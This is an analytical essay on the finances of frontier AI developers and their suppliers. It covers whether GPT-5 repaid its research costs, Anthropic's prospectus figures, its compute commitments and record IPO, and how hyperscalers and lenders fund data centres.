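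Amodei included inference in a later version, which he gave to Patel in early 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. In this version, a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to serve, and brings in $4 billion, so it makes $2 billion. The company spends $10 billion on the successor and loses $7 billion for the year. This model would break even at a margin of only 25 per cent, because Amodei doubled the revenue per dollar of training from the earlier version. The figures in both versions are invented. When Collison suggested that real models paid back in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make a specific claim and said only that the business looked very viable model by model.

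Amodei sees two ways for the growth to end. Models may become so expensive that nobody can train a larger one, and then training costs level off and the company becomes very profitable. Or models may stop improving, and the company will have spent a lot of money on one that earns no more than its predecessor. He described this as a one-time loss, after which the business returns to its earlier scale. If the $10 billion model in his example brought in only $2 billion, the company would lose $8 billion on it, more than seven times the combined profit of the first two models.

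Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* points out that the example also works only if customers keep paying enough extra for each improvement to maintain the ratio of revenue to training cost. If free models match a $10 billion model after six months, that model may never bring in its $20 billion in revenue.

### What GPT-5 brought in

Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) tested the argument on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, a study for Epoch AI written with the newsletter Exponential View. In March 2026, after hearing from people familiar with OpenAI's finances, they raised their estimate of inference costs and lowered their estimate of marketing costs by removing the compute used by free users.

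OpenAI does not publish financial results for individual models. Sevilla and colleagues therefore counted everything it sold while GPT-5 was its main model, from 7 August to 11 December 2025, including subscriptions, API access and older models. OpenAI's monthly revenue first passed $1 billion in July and reached about $1.7 billion by the end of the year. If it grew steadily between those points, it averaged about $1.5 billion a month while GPT-5 was the main model, for a total of $6.1 billion.

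For inference, they started from a reported gross margin of 33 per cent for all of 2025, which implies that OpenAI spent $8.8 billion on running its models. OpenAI earned 47 per cent of the year's revenue during GPT-5's four months, so they assigned those months the same share of the cost, about $4.1 billion, and added $0.2 billion for other computing expenses.

Staff costs required more guesswork. OpenAI had about 3,500 employees on average during the period and awarded $6 billion in shares over the year. Sevilla and colleagues assigned 40 per cent of pay to running the models and the rest to research, because OpenAI split its compute in about that proportion. They estimated marketing and administration costs from OpenAI's 2024 spending, scaled up for growth.

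| August to December 2025 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.1 |
| Inference and other computing | 4.3 |
| **Gross profit** | **1.8** |
| Staff who run and sell the models | 1.2 |
| Sales and marketing | 0.5 |
| Legal, office and administrative costs | 0.2 |
| **Operating result before research** | **−0.1** |

The gross margin was about 30 per cent. When Sevilla and colleagues varied their assumptions in a simulation, 90 per cent of the results fell between 25 and 45 per cent. The operating margin before research was close to zero, with a median of −5 per cent and a range from −30 to 10 per cent.

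The audited accounts that Zitron published three months later confirm the revenue for 2025 and show a higher gross margin of 43 per cent, which is still within the range. But OpenAI spent far more on marketing than Sevilla and colleagues assumed. After the cost of revenue, marketing and administration, but before research, OpenAI lost $1.73 billion in 2025, or about 13 cents per dollar of revenue. This loss is the same however OpenAI divides the cost of free users between inference and marketing. It contradicts Altman's remark that OpenAI would be very profitable without training, at least for 2025 and with marketing at its actual level.

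### Which research to charge to GPT-5

Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $15 billion on research and development in 2025, including $8.3 billion on compute and $4.6 billion on staff. There is no set rule for how much of this to assign to GPT-5. They chose to count the spending from 16 April, when OpenAI released its previous reasoning model, o3, until GPT-5's launch. They estimate that 35 per cent of the year's research and development spending fell in that period. That is about $5.3 billion, almost three times GPT-5's gross profit.

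The 35 per cent share looks too high, because the period covers 31 per cent of the year and falls mostly in the first half, when a growing budget is still small. If research spending grew steadily by a factor of 2.3 a year, as Sevilla and colleagues assume, the share is about 29 per cent and the cost $4.3 billion. GPT-5 then earned back about 42 per cent of its research cost instead of 34 per cent. Using the audited figures for both margin and research gives 47 per cent. GPT-5 did not earn back its research cost in any of these versions, but it came somewhat closer than the published estimate suggests.

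Amodei's example mentions only the cost of training a model. If the cost includes only the final training run, which is a small part of research spending, GPT-5 did earn it back. Its final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, which Epoch AI estimates ran for 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, GPT-4.5's run would have cost between $170 million and $800 million. GPT-5's gross profit would cover the higher figure twice.

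GPT-5 may therefore have repaid its training run but not its research. For the feedback loop, the relevant cost includes research, because OpenAI also has to pay for failed experiments and abandoned models. If no model is charged for them, every model can look profitable even if the company never makes a profit. Charging each model for the research done since the previous release counts every research dollar once.

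Calculated this way, the delay that Amodei describes explains less than half of OpenAI's loss. At the same growth rate, OpenAI spent about $6.3 billion on research while GPT-5 was on sale. Subtracting that from the gross profit leaves a loss of $4.5 billion. Matching GPT-5 with its own research instead, by subtracting the $4.3 billion spent in the months before the launch, leaves a loss of $2.5 billion. In Amodei's example, the delay explains the whole loss because he assumes that each model costs ten times as much as the last. OpenAI's research budget grew by less than half from one four-month period to the next.

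### Margin and payback time

The payback time depends on three quantities. If a model has to repay *K* dollars of research, brings in *r* dollars a month and has a gross margin of *m*, it needs

*K* / (*m* × *r*)

months to do so. Of the three, the margin is the most disputed, partly because of free users. Sevilla and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on serving paying users in 2025 and a similar amount on everyone else. Counting only the cost of paying users would raise the margin to about 66 per cent. This is a fair measure of what a subscriber is worth, but OpenAI still has to pay for the free users, who are also its main form of advertising.

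Microsoft's claim on about 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, by contrast, would reduce what OpenAI keeps. Over GPT-5's four months it would come to $1.2 billion, two-thirds of the gross profit, though neither company has confirmed the percentage and Microsoft also passes some revenue back to OpenAI. Sevilla and colleagues leave the claim out because it divides the proceeds between two companies and doesn't reflect what it costs to run a model. That makes sense for judging whether AI models in general can be profitable, but less sense for estimating how much OpenAI has left for its next training run.

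The table shows the payback time with revenue held at $1.5 billion a month. The last row uses the margin that Tom's Hardware calculated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

| Gross margin | Months to repay $5 billion | Months to repay $4.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (after Microsoft's share) | 33 | 29 |
| 30% (estimate for GPT-5) | 11 | 10 |
| 43% (OpenAI's 2025 accounts) | 8 | 7 |
| 66% (paying users only) | 5 | 4.3 |
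| 85% (Anthropic, 2026) | 4 | 3.4 |

GPT-5 was OpenAI's main model for four months. At its estimated margin, it would have taken ten or eleven months to earn back its cost, which is within the range that Collison suggested to Amodei. A model with the same sales and Anthropic's later margin would have paid for itself within the four months. More chips might also have helped, since traffic to OpenAI's API doubled within 48 hours of the launch and the company ran short of capacity, according to Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025).

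The four-month lifespan is also debatable. Sevilla and colleagues stop counting at the release of GPT-5.2, which has more recent training data and, by some accounts, a new architecture. If GPT-5.2 counts as the same model, the next three months add about $2 billion of gross profit, for a total of about $4 billion. But then the cost of developing GPT-5.2 also counts, and even two more months of research would raise the total cost to more than $7 billion. Sevilla and colleagues thought another three months of sales might cover the difference if the true cost was no higher than this minimum.

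### What a loss-making model leaves behind

Some of the research behind GPT-5 will also help with later models, so charging all of it to GPT-5 may be unfair. Anthropic makes a strong version of this argument in its stock market filing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company uses each version of Claude to help build the next. At customer prices, its internal use of Claude has been worth more than its monthly payroll, excluding pay in shares, since April 2026. Sales to customers therefore don't capture all of a model's value to its developer.

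But GPT-5 also benefited from earlier research that Sevilla and colleagues did not count among its costs, including work on the earlier reasoning models o1 and o3. If each model contributes about as much to later models as it gains from earlier ones, adjusting for both leaves the result unchanged. The result improves only if the research GPT-5 contributes is worth more than the research it drew on, which is plausible when budgets are growing, but nobody has measured it. A commenter on Obsolete takes the opposite view, comparing research to ripening fruit and saying it becomes worthless within months of a competitor's next release. On that view, research should be counted with the cost of serving customers, and the commenter would judge developers by the half-life of a model's advantage.

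A model can also attract capital without making a profit. In March 2026, three months after GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-5, OpenAI completed its $122 billion funding round, led by Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank according to Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up*. The round was roughly 40 times the shortfall on GPT-5. Sevilla and colleagues compare OpenAI with the taxi company Uber, which accumulated a deficit of $32.5 billion over 14 years before its first profitable year in 2023. The comparison shows that investors can wait years for a profit, but it is less useful for judging whether a model can earn back its cost, because Uber did not have to replace its main product every few months.

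Revenue may eventually outgrow the research budget. At a gross margin of 33 per cent, OpenAI would need revenue of about $45 billion a year to cover the $15 billion it spent on research in 2025, and its run rate passed that level in the autumn of 2026. This supports Altman's claim that OpenAI is not yet profitable because its training spending keeps growing, although it would still have to pay for marketing and administration. The claim also assumes that customers would have stayed if OpenAI had stopped increasing its research budget while its rivals kept increasing theirs.

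### Why competition shortens a model's earning life

Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. OpenAI reportedly declared a "code red" in response, and it then released GPT-5.2. GPT-5 still worked as well as it had in August, but customers had a better alternative. A rival's release can therefore lower a model's price, draw away its customers or force its developer to replace it early. In each case, the developer has already paid for the research and has less time, or less profit each month, to recover the cost.

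When Patel pressed him on competition, Amodei said he expects a few firms to be able to keep their margins because of the Cournot equilibrium, a standard economic result in which a small number of sellers each choose how much to supply and the price settles above cost. He also pointed to cloud companies, which make money although their services differ less than AI models do. This is a good reason to expect positive gross margins, but not to expect models to last long, because three companies can all charge well above the cost of inference and still make each other's models obsolete every few months. Amodei also expects the companies to compete by raising their research budgets, which increases the amount each model has to earn back.

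A developer can protect itself by making its products harder to leave. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that companies may specialise, as Anthropic has done with programming, or build models that learn from each customer and so become hard to replace. They also think models can stay relevant for longer than GPT-5 did. OpenAI's releases in 2026 don't yet show this. GPT-6 came out in September and GPT-6.2 had followed by November, so GPT-6 was OpenAI's newest model for less time than GPT-5 had been. However, a new version number is only a rough guide to how much new research a release required.

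## Anthropic: revenue overtakes the compute bill

In the first quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned 40 cents of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute, a worse ratio than OpenAI's for that year. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08. The figures come from the prospectus Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026, shortly before it first sold shares to the public, and from an amendment on 2 November that added third-quarter figures.

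The table compares the first halves of the two years. The revenue and compute figures come from Tom's Hardware, and the operating losses come from The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026).

| $ billion | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.16 | 16.29 |
| All compute and infrastructure | 2.33 | 8.95 |
| Serving paying customers | 1.02 | 2.38 |
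| Operating loss | 2.14 | 0.69 |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold, while its compute bill nearly quadrupled. Most of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by the token, many of them for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier, excluding individual subscribers, were spending about nine times as much as they had then.

### The $80.7 billion net loss

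Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) attributes $72.4 billion of the net loss to a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. A convertible note is a loan that the investor can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends $1 billion and can exchange the loan for shares then worth $1 billion. If the share price triples, the note is worth $3 billion, and accounting rules require the company to record the extra $2 billion as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

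Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, call this a one-time charge, but Anthropic has recorded one every year as its valuation rose: $1 billion in 2023, $5.4 billion in 2024 and $34.3 billion in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026 the charge was $94.3 billion. Once investors exchange the notes for shares, the charges on them should end, and thezvi suggests treating the notes as already exchanged. The real cost is that existing shareholders' stakes shrink, which doesn't reduce what Anthropic can spend on compute.

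### From revenue to money for more compute

Tom's Hardware calculates that at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on serving paying customers, and that the gross margin was about 85 per cent. In the self-financing formula, *s* / (1 − *m*), these figures give 0.27 / 0.15, or $1.80 of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. A year earlier the serving share was 44 per cent and the margin 12 per cent, which gives 50 cents.

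The ratio improved only because the margin rose. The cost of earning a dollar of revenue, 1 − *m*, fell from 88 cents to 15, which by itself would have multiplied the ratio by about six. But Anthropic also moved compute spending away from serving customers and towards research, training and its own use of Claude, which offset part of the gain. A company short of money would normally shift spending towards serving customers.

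Revenue also has to cover costs other than compute. Anthropic spent $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners in the first half of 2026, mostly on fees to companies that resell Claude, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Its accounts imply about $4.8 billion more in costs for staff and everything else. Of that, OnlyCFO's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) puts pay in shares at $2.2 billion, which leaves about $2.6 billion for the rest.

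| After paying for | Revenue left per compute dollar |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | $1.82 |
| Partner fees and marketing | $1.46 |
| Staff and other costs, except pay in shares | $1.17 |
| Pay in shares | $0.92 |

The second row is the fairest comparison with OpenAI, which excludes most resellers' fees from its revenue. A source told Axios that excluding them would cut Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 per cent. The prospectus suggests a larger cut, because partner fees rose by $2.7 billion in a year, an increase equal to 17 per cent of first-half revenue, though not all of the fees would necessarily be deducted. Even at $1.46, Anthropic earned about twice as much revenue per dollar of compute as OpenAI is likely to earn in 2026.

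The third row is the best measure of self-financing, because pay in shares uses no cash. The figure of $1.17 means Anthropic could have increased its compute spending by 17 per cent from one half-year to the next without new money. But its spending in the first nine months of 2026 was more than four times the amount a year earlier. Its entire 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion would have paid for only a quarter of that spending.

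Anthropic could grow so much faster because its suppliers bill it only as capacity comes into use. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on the amended prospectus, reports that operations brought in $6.6 billion more cash than they used in those nine months. By the end of June, investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic, and it still had $131.7 billion. Their money has mostly served as a reserve, which makes it easier for Anthropic to sign contracts for compute it will pay for later.

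### Capacity ordered before the surge

The ratio changed more suddenly than Anthropic's half-year totals show. The quarterly figures below combine Sacra's numbers with those in Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) and a Wall Street Journal figure for 2025 that thezvi quotes. Several are differences between published totals, so their last digits are approximate.

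| Quarter | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute ($ billion) | Revenue per compute dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 0.38 | 0.94 | $0.40 |
| Second, 2025 | 0.79 | 1.39 | $0.57 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.38 | 2.05 | $0.67 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.04 | 2.9 | $0.70 |
| First, 2026 | 4.73 | 3.39 | $1.40 |
| Second, 2026 | 11.56 | 5.56 | $2.08 |
| Third, 2026 | 16.96 | 9.86 | $1.72 |

For most of 2025 the ratio rose slowly. Then, in two quarters, revenue grew nearly sixfold while compute spending did not even double. Anthropic attributes this to buying most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and recording the expense when the capacity becomes available. Much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026 was therefore ordered between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, when its revenue was under $1 billion a quarter, and the bill for that capacity did not change when demand surged.

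In November 2025 Anthropic forecast revenue of $15.2 billion for all of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is betting on an audacious leap* (2025), and it passed that figure in the first half. It also hoped to raise its gross margin from minus 94 per cent in 2024 to 77 per cent by 2028. Amodei's argument that profits in this industry mostly reflect errors in forecasting demand fits these two quarters well, since Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in a quarter when it had badly underestimated demand.

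The error became more expensive in the third quarter, when Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it said cost significantly more than capacity under its multi-year agreements. From the second quarter to the third, revenue rose by only $1.25 for each additional dollar spent on compute, compared with more than $3 from the first quarter to the second.

Price cuts explain a smaller part of the decline. To keep the ratio at $2.08, Anthropic would have needed about $3.6 billion more revenue in the third quarter. It estimates that lower prices cost it $600 million, or about a sixth of that.

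The second quarter may also have looked better than it was. Analytics Drift (2026) reports that Anthropic paid a reduced rate in May and June for the chips it rents from SpaceX, whose full price was then $1.25 billion a month. If the chips were free in those two months, paying full price would have added $2.5 billion to Anthropic's bill and lowered the ratio to about $1.43. The real discount was presumably smaller, but a $1 billion discount would have been enough to account for the whole operating profit. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) suggests that the end of this discount may have raised costs in the third quarter.

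Anthropic returned to an operating loss in the third quarter, losing $567 million. The Tribune reports that the company mainly blamed short-term compute, but it also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Its adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donations and share-based pay, still fell from 19 to 15 per cent, so compute did make the business less profitable, but by less than the return to a loss suggests.

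### Will the margin outlast the shortage?

Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* says a developer in that position can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy more expensive compute elsewhere.

Usage limits are the cheapest of these for Anthropic. Individual plans cost $20 a month, or $100 or $200 with higher allowances. Subscribers who reach their limit have already paid, so cutting off further use saves compute without losing that month's fee. Some then move to a larger plan or pay for extra use by the token. Limits therefore raise the gross margin, though they may drive away heavy users. They cost Anthropic more with business customers who pay for each token, because every request it turns away is a lost sale.

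Consumption charges of this kind made up 83 per cent of revenue in the first half of 2026 but, judging by Sacra's nine-month total, about 75 per cent in the third quarter. Subscriptions were growing faster, so the allowances matter more to the margin than they did in the spring.

The shortage was partly Anthropic's choice. It describes its compute as a single resource shared by all its work, and at least two-thirds of its compute spending in the first half went on training, research and internal use. Each dollar it spent on serving customers brought in almost $7. If the customers it turned away would have paid as much as existing ones, moving $1 billion of compute from research to serving them would have added nearly $7 billion of revenue, though they might have paid much less. Like OpenAI, Anthropic kept the compute for research.

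Once capacity is plentiful, Anthropic and its competitors will have less reason to limit usage. Anthropic warns investors that its margins may fall as new hardware arrives before the revenue to support it. With 27 per cent of compute spending going on customers, a margin of 85 per cent gives $1.80 of revenue per dollar spent on compute, 75 per cent gives $1.08 and 70 per cent gives 90 cents. Anthropic could offset some of this decline by using a larger share of its compute for customers, if there is enough demand.

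There are also reasons to expect serving costs to keep falling. Multi-year capacity is cheaper than the short-term compute it would replace, so the end of the shortage should remove one of the costs that hurt the third quarter. The models are becoming more efficient too. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, does the same tasks as Opus 5 for about 40 per cent less, through a mix of lower prices and greater efficiency, and that its margins did not suffer. Nobody outside the company can check the claim about margins yet, because the published accounts cover only a few days of Opus 5.5 sales.

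OnlyCFO makes a more basic objection to the 85 per cent figure, which is that Anthropic's gross margin leaves out the cost of replacing its models. In the third quarter, over 80 per cent of the company's revenue came from model versions less than six months old. If half of research and development spending counted as a cost of revenue, the first-half margin would be about 55 per cent.

OnlyCFO's choice to count half of research and development was arbitrary, but counting all of it would still leave a margin of about 26 per cent. Its numbers imply that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's gross profit for the period, $13.9 billion, was about 1.4 times that amount, whereas GPT-5 earned back less than half of its own research cost while it was OpenAI's main model. This is the clearest evidence so far that a frontier developer can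 pay for its next models from sales of its current ones, at least while customers are competing for its capacity.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic responded to the surge by ordering much more compute. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $314 billion by the end of September 2026. Its signed leases that had not yet begun, mostly for compute and infrastructure, rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion in the first half of the year. If the usual lag of 12 to 18 months holds, much of this capacity will start to arrive in 2027, when Anthropic will find out whether it has overestimated demand this time.

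Press reports give different totals for these commitments because they count different things. The lowest, about $450 billion, is the Wall Street Journal's figure for cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, most of which Anthropic cannot cancel. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) describes two others. In September, Reuters cited an earlier, confidential draft of the prospectus in which Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80 per cent of it payable whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch later added up the deals in the public version, including estimates, upper limits and contracts that Anthropic can leave, to get a total of up to $807 billion.

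The amended prospectus gave the company's own total, $895.4 billion, which covers purchase commitments and leases of every length, including those that haven't begun. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) notes that the figure excludes two planned purchases with no fixed price: another $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's chips, and more than $20 billion of chips from AMD. With both included, the total is slightly over $1 trillion.

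The largest contracts within the official total add up to about $644 billion.

| Supplier | Amount ($ billion) | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | about 161 | No, except after a default |
| Google | at least 121 | No, unless Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | up to 120.5 | Yes, from early 2027, with 90 days' notice |
| Amazon | at least 110 | No, unless Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
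| Microsoft | at least 45 | Only for a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | up to 45 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | about 41 | Partly, if Lambda fails to secure a site in time |

Cancelling the SpaceXAI rental early in 2027 would remove most of its $120.5 billion, but Anthropic would still have about $775 billion of commitments. Most of the other exits apply only if a supplier fails to deliver, so they don't help if the data centres open on time and customers have gone elsewhere. Suppliers could well be late, since many have to borrow to buy the chips. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports Anthropic's warning to investors that its partners may fail to raise the money. If that happened, Anthropic would owe less but also have less compute to sell.

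At the end of September, Anthropic's customers had signed contracts for $13.8 billion of future revenue, about 1.5 per cent of what Anthropic had agreed to spend. The rest of the money has to come from customers who can reduce their use at any time. The five largest customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The payments are spread over many years, however. Anthropic expects $69.8 billion to fall due in the 12 months after September 2026, $447.5 billion (including that sum) by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Sacra estimates that annualised revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, more than the amount due in those first 12 months.

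### The listing and the reserve

The share sale added a great deal to Anthropic's reserve. On 18 November the company priced the shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 range set a week earlier, and increased the number on offer from 825 million to about 980 million. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) calls the sale the largest public offering on record, at $81.3 billion. Some of the shares came from existing holders, so Anthropic was due to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Anthropic raised another $26 billion privately from companies including its suppliers Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and AMD.

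Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, valuing the company at about $2 trillion, then fell to about $99. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) says investors worry that the industry's spending and debts may never pay off. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic would like to borrow at some point and hopes to earn an investment-grade credit rating. Its bonds are rated one notch below that.

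With the money from both sales, Anthropic has about $237 billion. As a rough calculation, suppose growth stopped and revenue stayed at $80 billion a year, while costs other than compute were $20 billion a year, slightly more than the third-quarter accounts imply. By the end of 2030, Anthropic would have taken in $340 billion and owed about $530 billion, including $447.5 billion for contracted compute. The reserve would cover the gap of roughly $190 billion, with some left over. If revenue were instead about $70 billion a year, close to the third-quarter pace, the reserve would be just enough to last through 2030.

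OpenAI does much worse on a similar test, which assumed it would have to pay for all its commitments by 2030. About half of Anthropic's bill comes after 2030, and its current sales bring in more than they cost. But in this scenario Anthropic would do no more than survive. Its contracts would supply about $105 billion of compute a year, so revenue of $80 billion would return it to 76 cents of revenue per dollar of compute. It would also have no money for the additional chips from Google and AMD, and would still owe about $448 billion after 2030.

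Anthropic needs much more revenue to satisfy shareholders than to survive. *The Fantastical Promises of a $2 Trillion IPO* (econjared, 2026) estimates that it would need $519 billion a year by 2031 to justify a $2 trillion valuation and give investors a 10 per cent annual return. At half that revenue, the company might still be able to pay its suppliers, but its shares would lose about half their value and it would find it harder to raise money for the next round of data centres.

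### Two readings of the third quarter

Whether Anthropic can fill the capacity it has ordered depends on why its growth slowed in the summer of 2026. Revenue rose by 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites calculations by the analyst Henry Blodget that monthly revenue growth fell from 88 per cent in February to 4 per cent in September.

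According to Understanding AI, Anthropic's revenue may keep growing exponentially, which would easily cover its compute costs, or demand for Claude Code and the company's other products may be close to saturation.

Thezvi takes the first view and blames the slowdown on a few months when Anthropic's models compared badly with its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, and OpenAI's new model was impressive. Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic back in front, and thezvi expects a strong fourth quarter. Anthropic also mentions seasonal effects. The Irish Times finds this less convincing because seasonal patterns usually show up in mature businesses, not companies growing this fast.

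A shortage of compute doesn't explain third-quarter sales well, though it could also have held them back. Anthropic's compute spending rose by 78 per cent, much faster than its revenue. Some of the increase went on higher prices and some on research, so the capacity available to customers grew by less. Even so, a company with many customers waiting to pay full price would normally turn extra compute into sales faster than Anthropic did.

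The evidence for saturation comes mostly from large customers. Meta and Microsoft spent billions of dollars on Anthropic's models and have since encouraged their staff to use in-house tools. Other companies have begun to limit what their engineers spend on AI. Daily use of Codex, OpenAI's rival to Claude Code, has grown tenfold since early August. Some of this is competition rather than saturation, but competition also reduces Anthropic's ability to pay for its contracts. Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expects the company to be profitable for another quarter or two and then return to losses.

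The figures since September slightly support the optimists' view. Sacra's estimate of annualised revenue rose from $65 billion in July to $80 billion at the end of October, or about 7 per cent a month. Anthropic could meet its obligations without returning to the growth of early 2026. At September's rate of 4 per cent a month, or 60 per cent a year, annualised revenue would reach about $128 billion by October 2027. That would exceed the roughly $116 billion a year that its existing contracts require, on average, from then until the end of 2030, but would leave only about $12 billion for everything else, including staff and reseller fees.

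## Cloud companies and lenders: chips bought ahead of revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for much of their compute only once it is running, so someone else has to pay for the chips and buildings first. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run. To cover the running costs and recover the upfront cost in five years, the owner would have to charge about $8.5 billion a year in rent, before interest and profit.

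Five American companies, known as hyperscalers, buy most of the chips: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (which owns Google), Meta and Oracle. Meta builds mainly for itself, while the others also rent capacity to AI developers. They started with money from their older businesses in software, online shopping, advertising and databases, because income from AI was far too small. Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $37 billion a year by July 2026, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment boom puts Big Tech's free cash flow under pressure* (2026). Microsoft's capital expenditure in the next quarter was $45.2 billion. Some of that was not for AI, but the companies don't consistently report AI spending separately.

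### Spending overtakes cash flow

In June 2026 Epoch AI compared the five companies' operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment, with their capital expenditure, measured as cash payments for property and equipment. From the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, cash flow grew by about 23 per cent a year and capital expenditure by about 70 per cent. If both trends continued, capital expenditure would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. This was a simple extrapolation, and starting the cash-flow trend at a different date moved the estimate to anywhere between the second and fourth quarters.

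The five companies' spending overtook their cash flow in the third quarter, as predicted. They spent $230 billion and generated $199 billion, according to a Binance Research count in CryptoPotato's *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI*. A separate Reuters analysis, which Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* summarises, gives $556.9 billion of spending and $542.9 billion of cash flow for the first nine months of the year. Advisor Perspectives (2026) reports that spending overtook cash flow a quarter earlier. Business Today's *AI boom's hidden bill* reports that the investment bank Jefferies still found a $7 billion surplus in the second quarter, but apparently without counting Oracle.

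Epoch AI's dates for individual companies were less accurate. The table lists them with each company's free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital expenditure). The cash flow figures for four of the companies come from Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of a Financial Times report. Oracle's figure is the Binance total minus those four.

| Company | Projected crossing | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 ($ billion) |
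|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Already crossed | about −6 |
| Amazon | Mid-2026 | −33.5 |
| Alphabet | First quarter of 2027 | −9.1 |
| Meta | Third quarter of 2027 | −2.1 |
| Microsoft | Third quarter of 2028 | 18.6 |

Alphabet was two quarters early and Meta was a year early. Over the first nine months of 2026, the group's cash flow rose by 29 per cent, faster than its earlier trend, but capital expenditure doubled. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39 per cent in the third quarter, but the company still had by far the largest shortfall.

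All five remain profitable, because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its useful life. A company that pays $50 billion upfront for servers with a five-year life records an expense of only $10 billion a year, called depreciation. In the second quarter, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta recorded $44.5 billion of depreciation, against capital expenditure of about $165 billion. Today's spending will reduce profits for years unless the new equipment brings in enough revenue to make up for it.

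The companies have covered the gap partly by cutting share buybacks. They spent $81.8 billion on these in the first nine months of 2025 but only $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026. Alphabet also raised $84.75 billion by selling new shares in June, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026). Oracle depends most heavily on outside money. In the financial year ending May 2026, its capital expenditure was $55.7 billion and its operating cash flow was $32 billion.

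Borrowing supplies much of the rest. The Bank of England expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of debt in 2026, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. That figure excludes much of what they owe, because a company can have a separate firm borrow the money for a data centre, build it and lease it to the company. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the lease works like a debt but mostly stays off the company's balance sheet. Epoch AI's measure also leaves out new leases, since they use little cash at signing. The Bank of England estimates that the hyperscalers' debt and off-balance-sheet commitments total more than $4 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4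 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026).

While companies could fund all their AI spending from their older businesses, they could ignore doubts about AI revenue. But a lender has to judge before each new project whether the customer will still be paying in five or ten years.

### How lenders paid for Anthropic's chips

In November 2025, with annualised revenue below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American data centres. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies have raised for the plan. The largest part is $34.5 billion for more than one gigawatt of tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom makes.

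The borrower is AI XPV Platform, a company created for the purpose, rather than Anthropic. It borrows the money from investors led by Apollo-managed funds, with Blackstone and several global banks, then buys the racks of chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and gradually repay the loans. The racks are collateral, so if Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have them sold to recover money.

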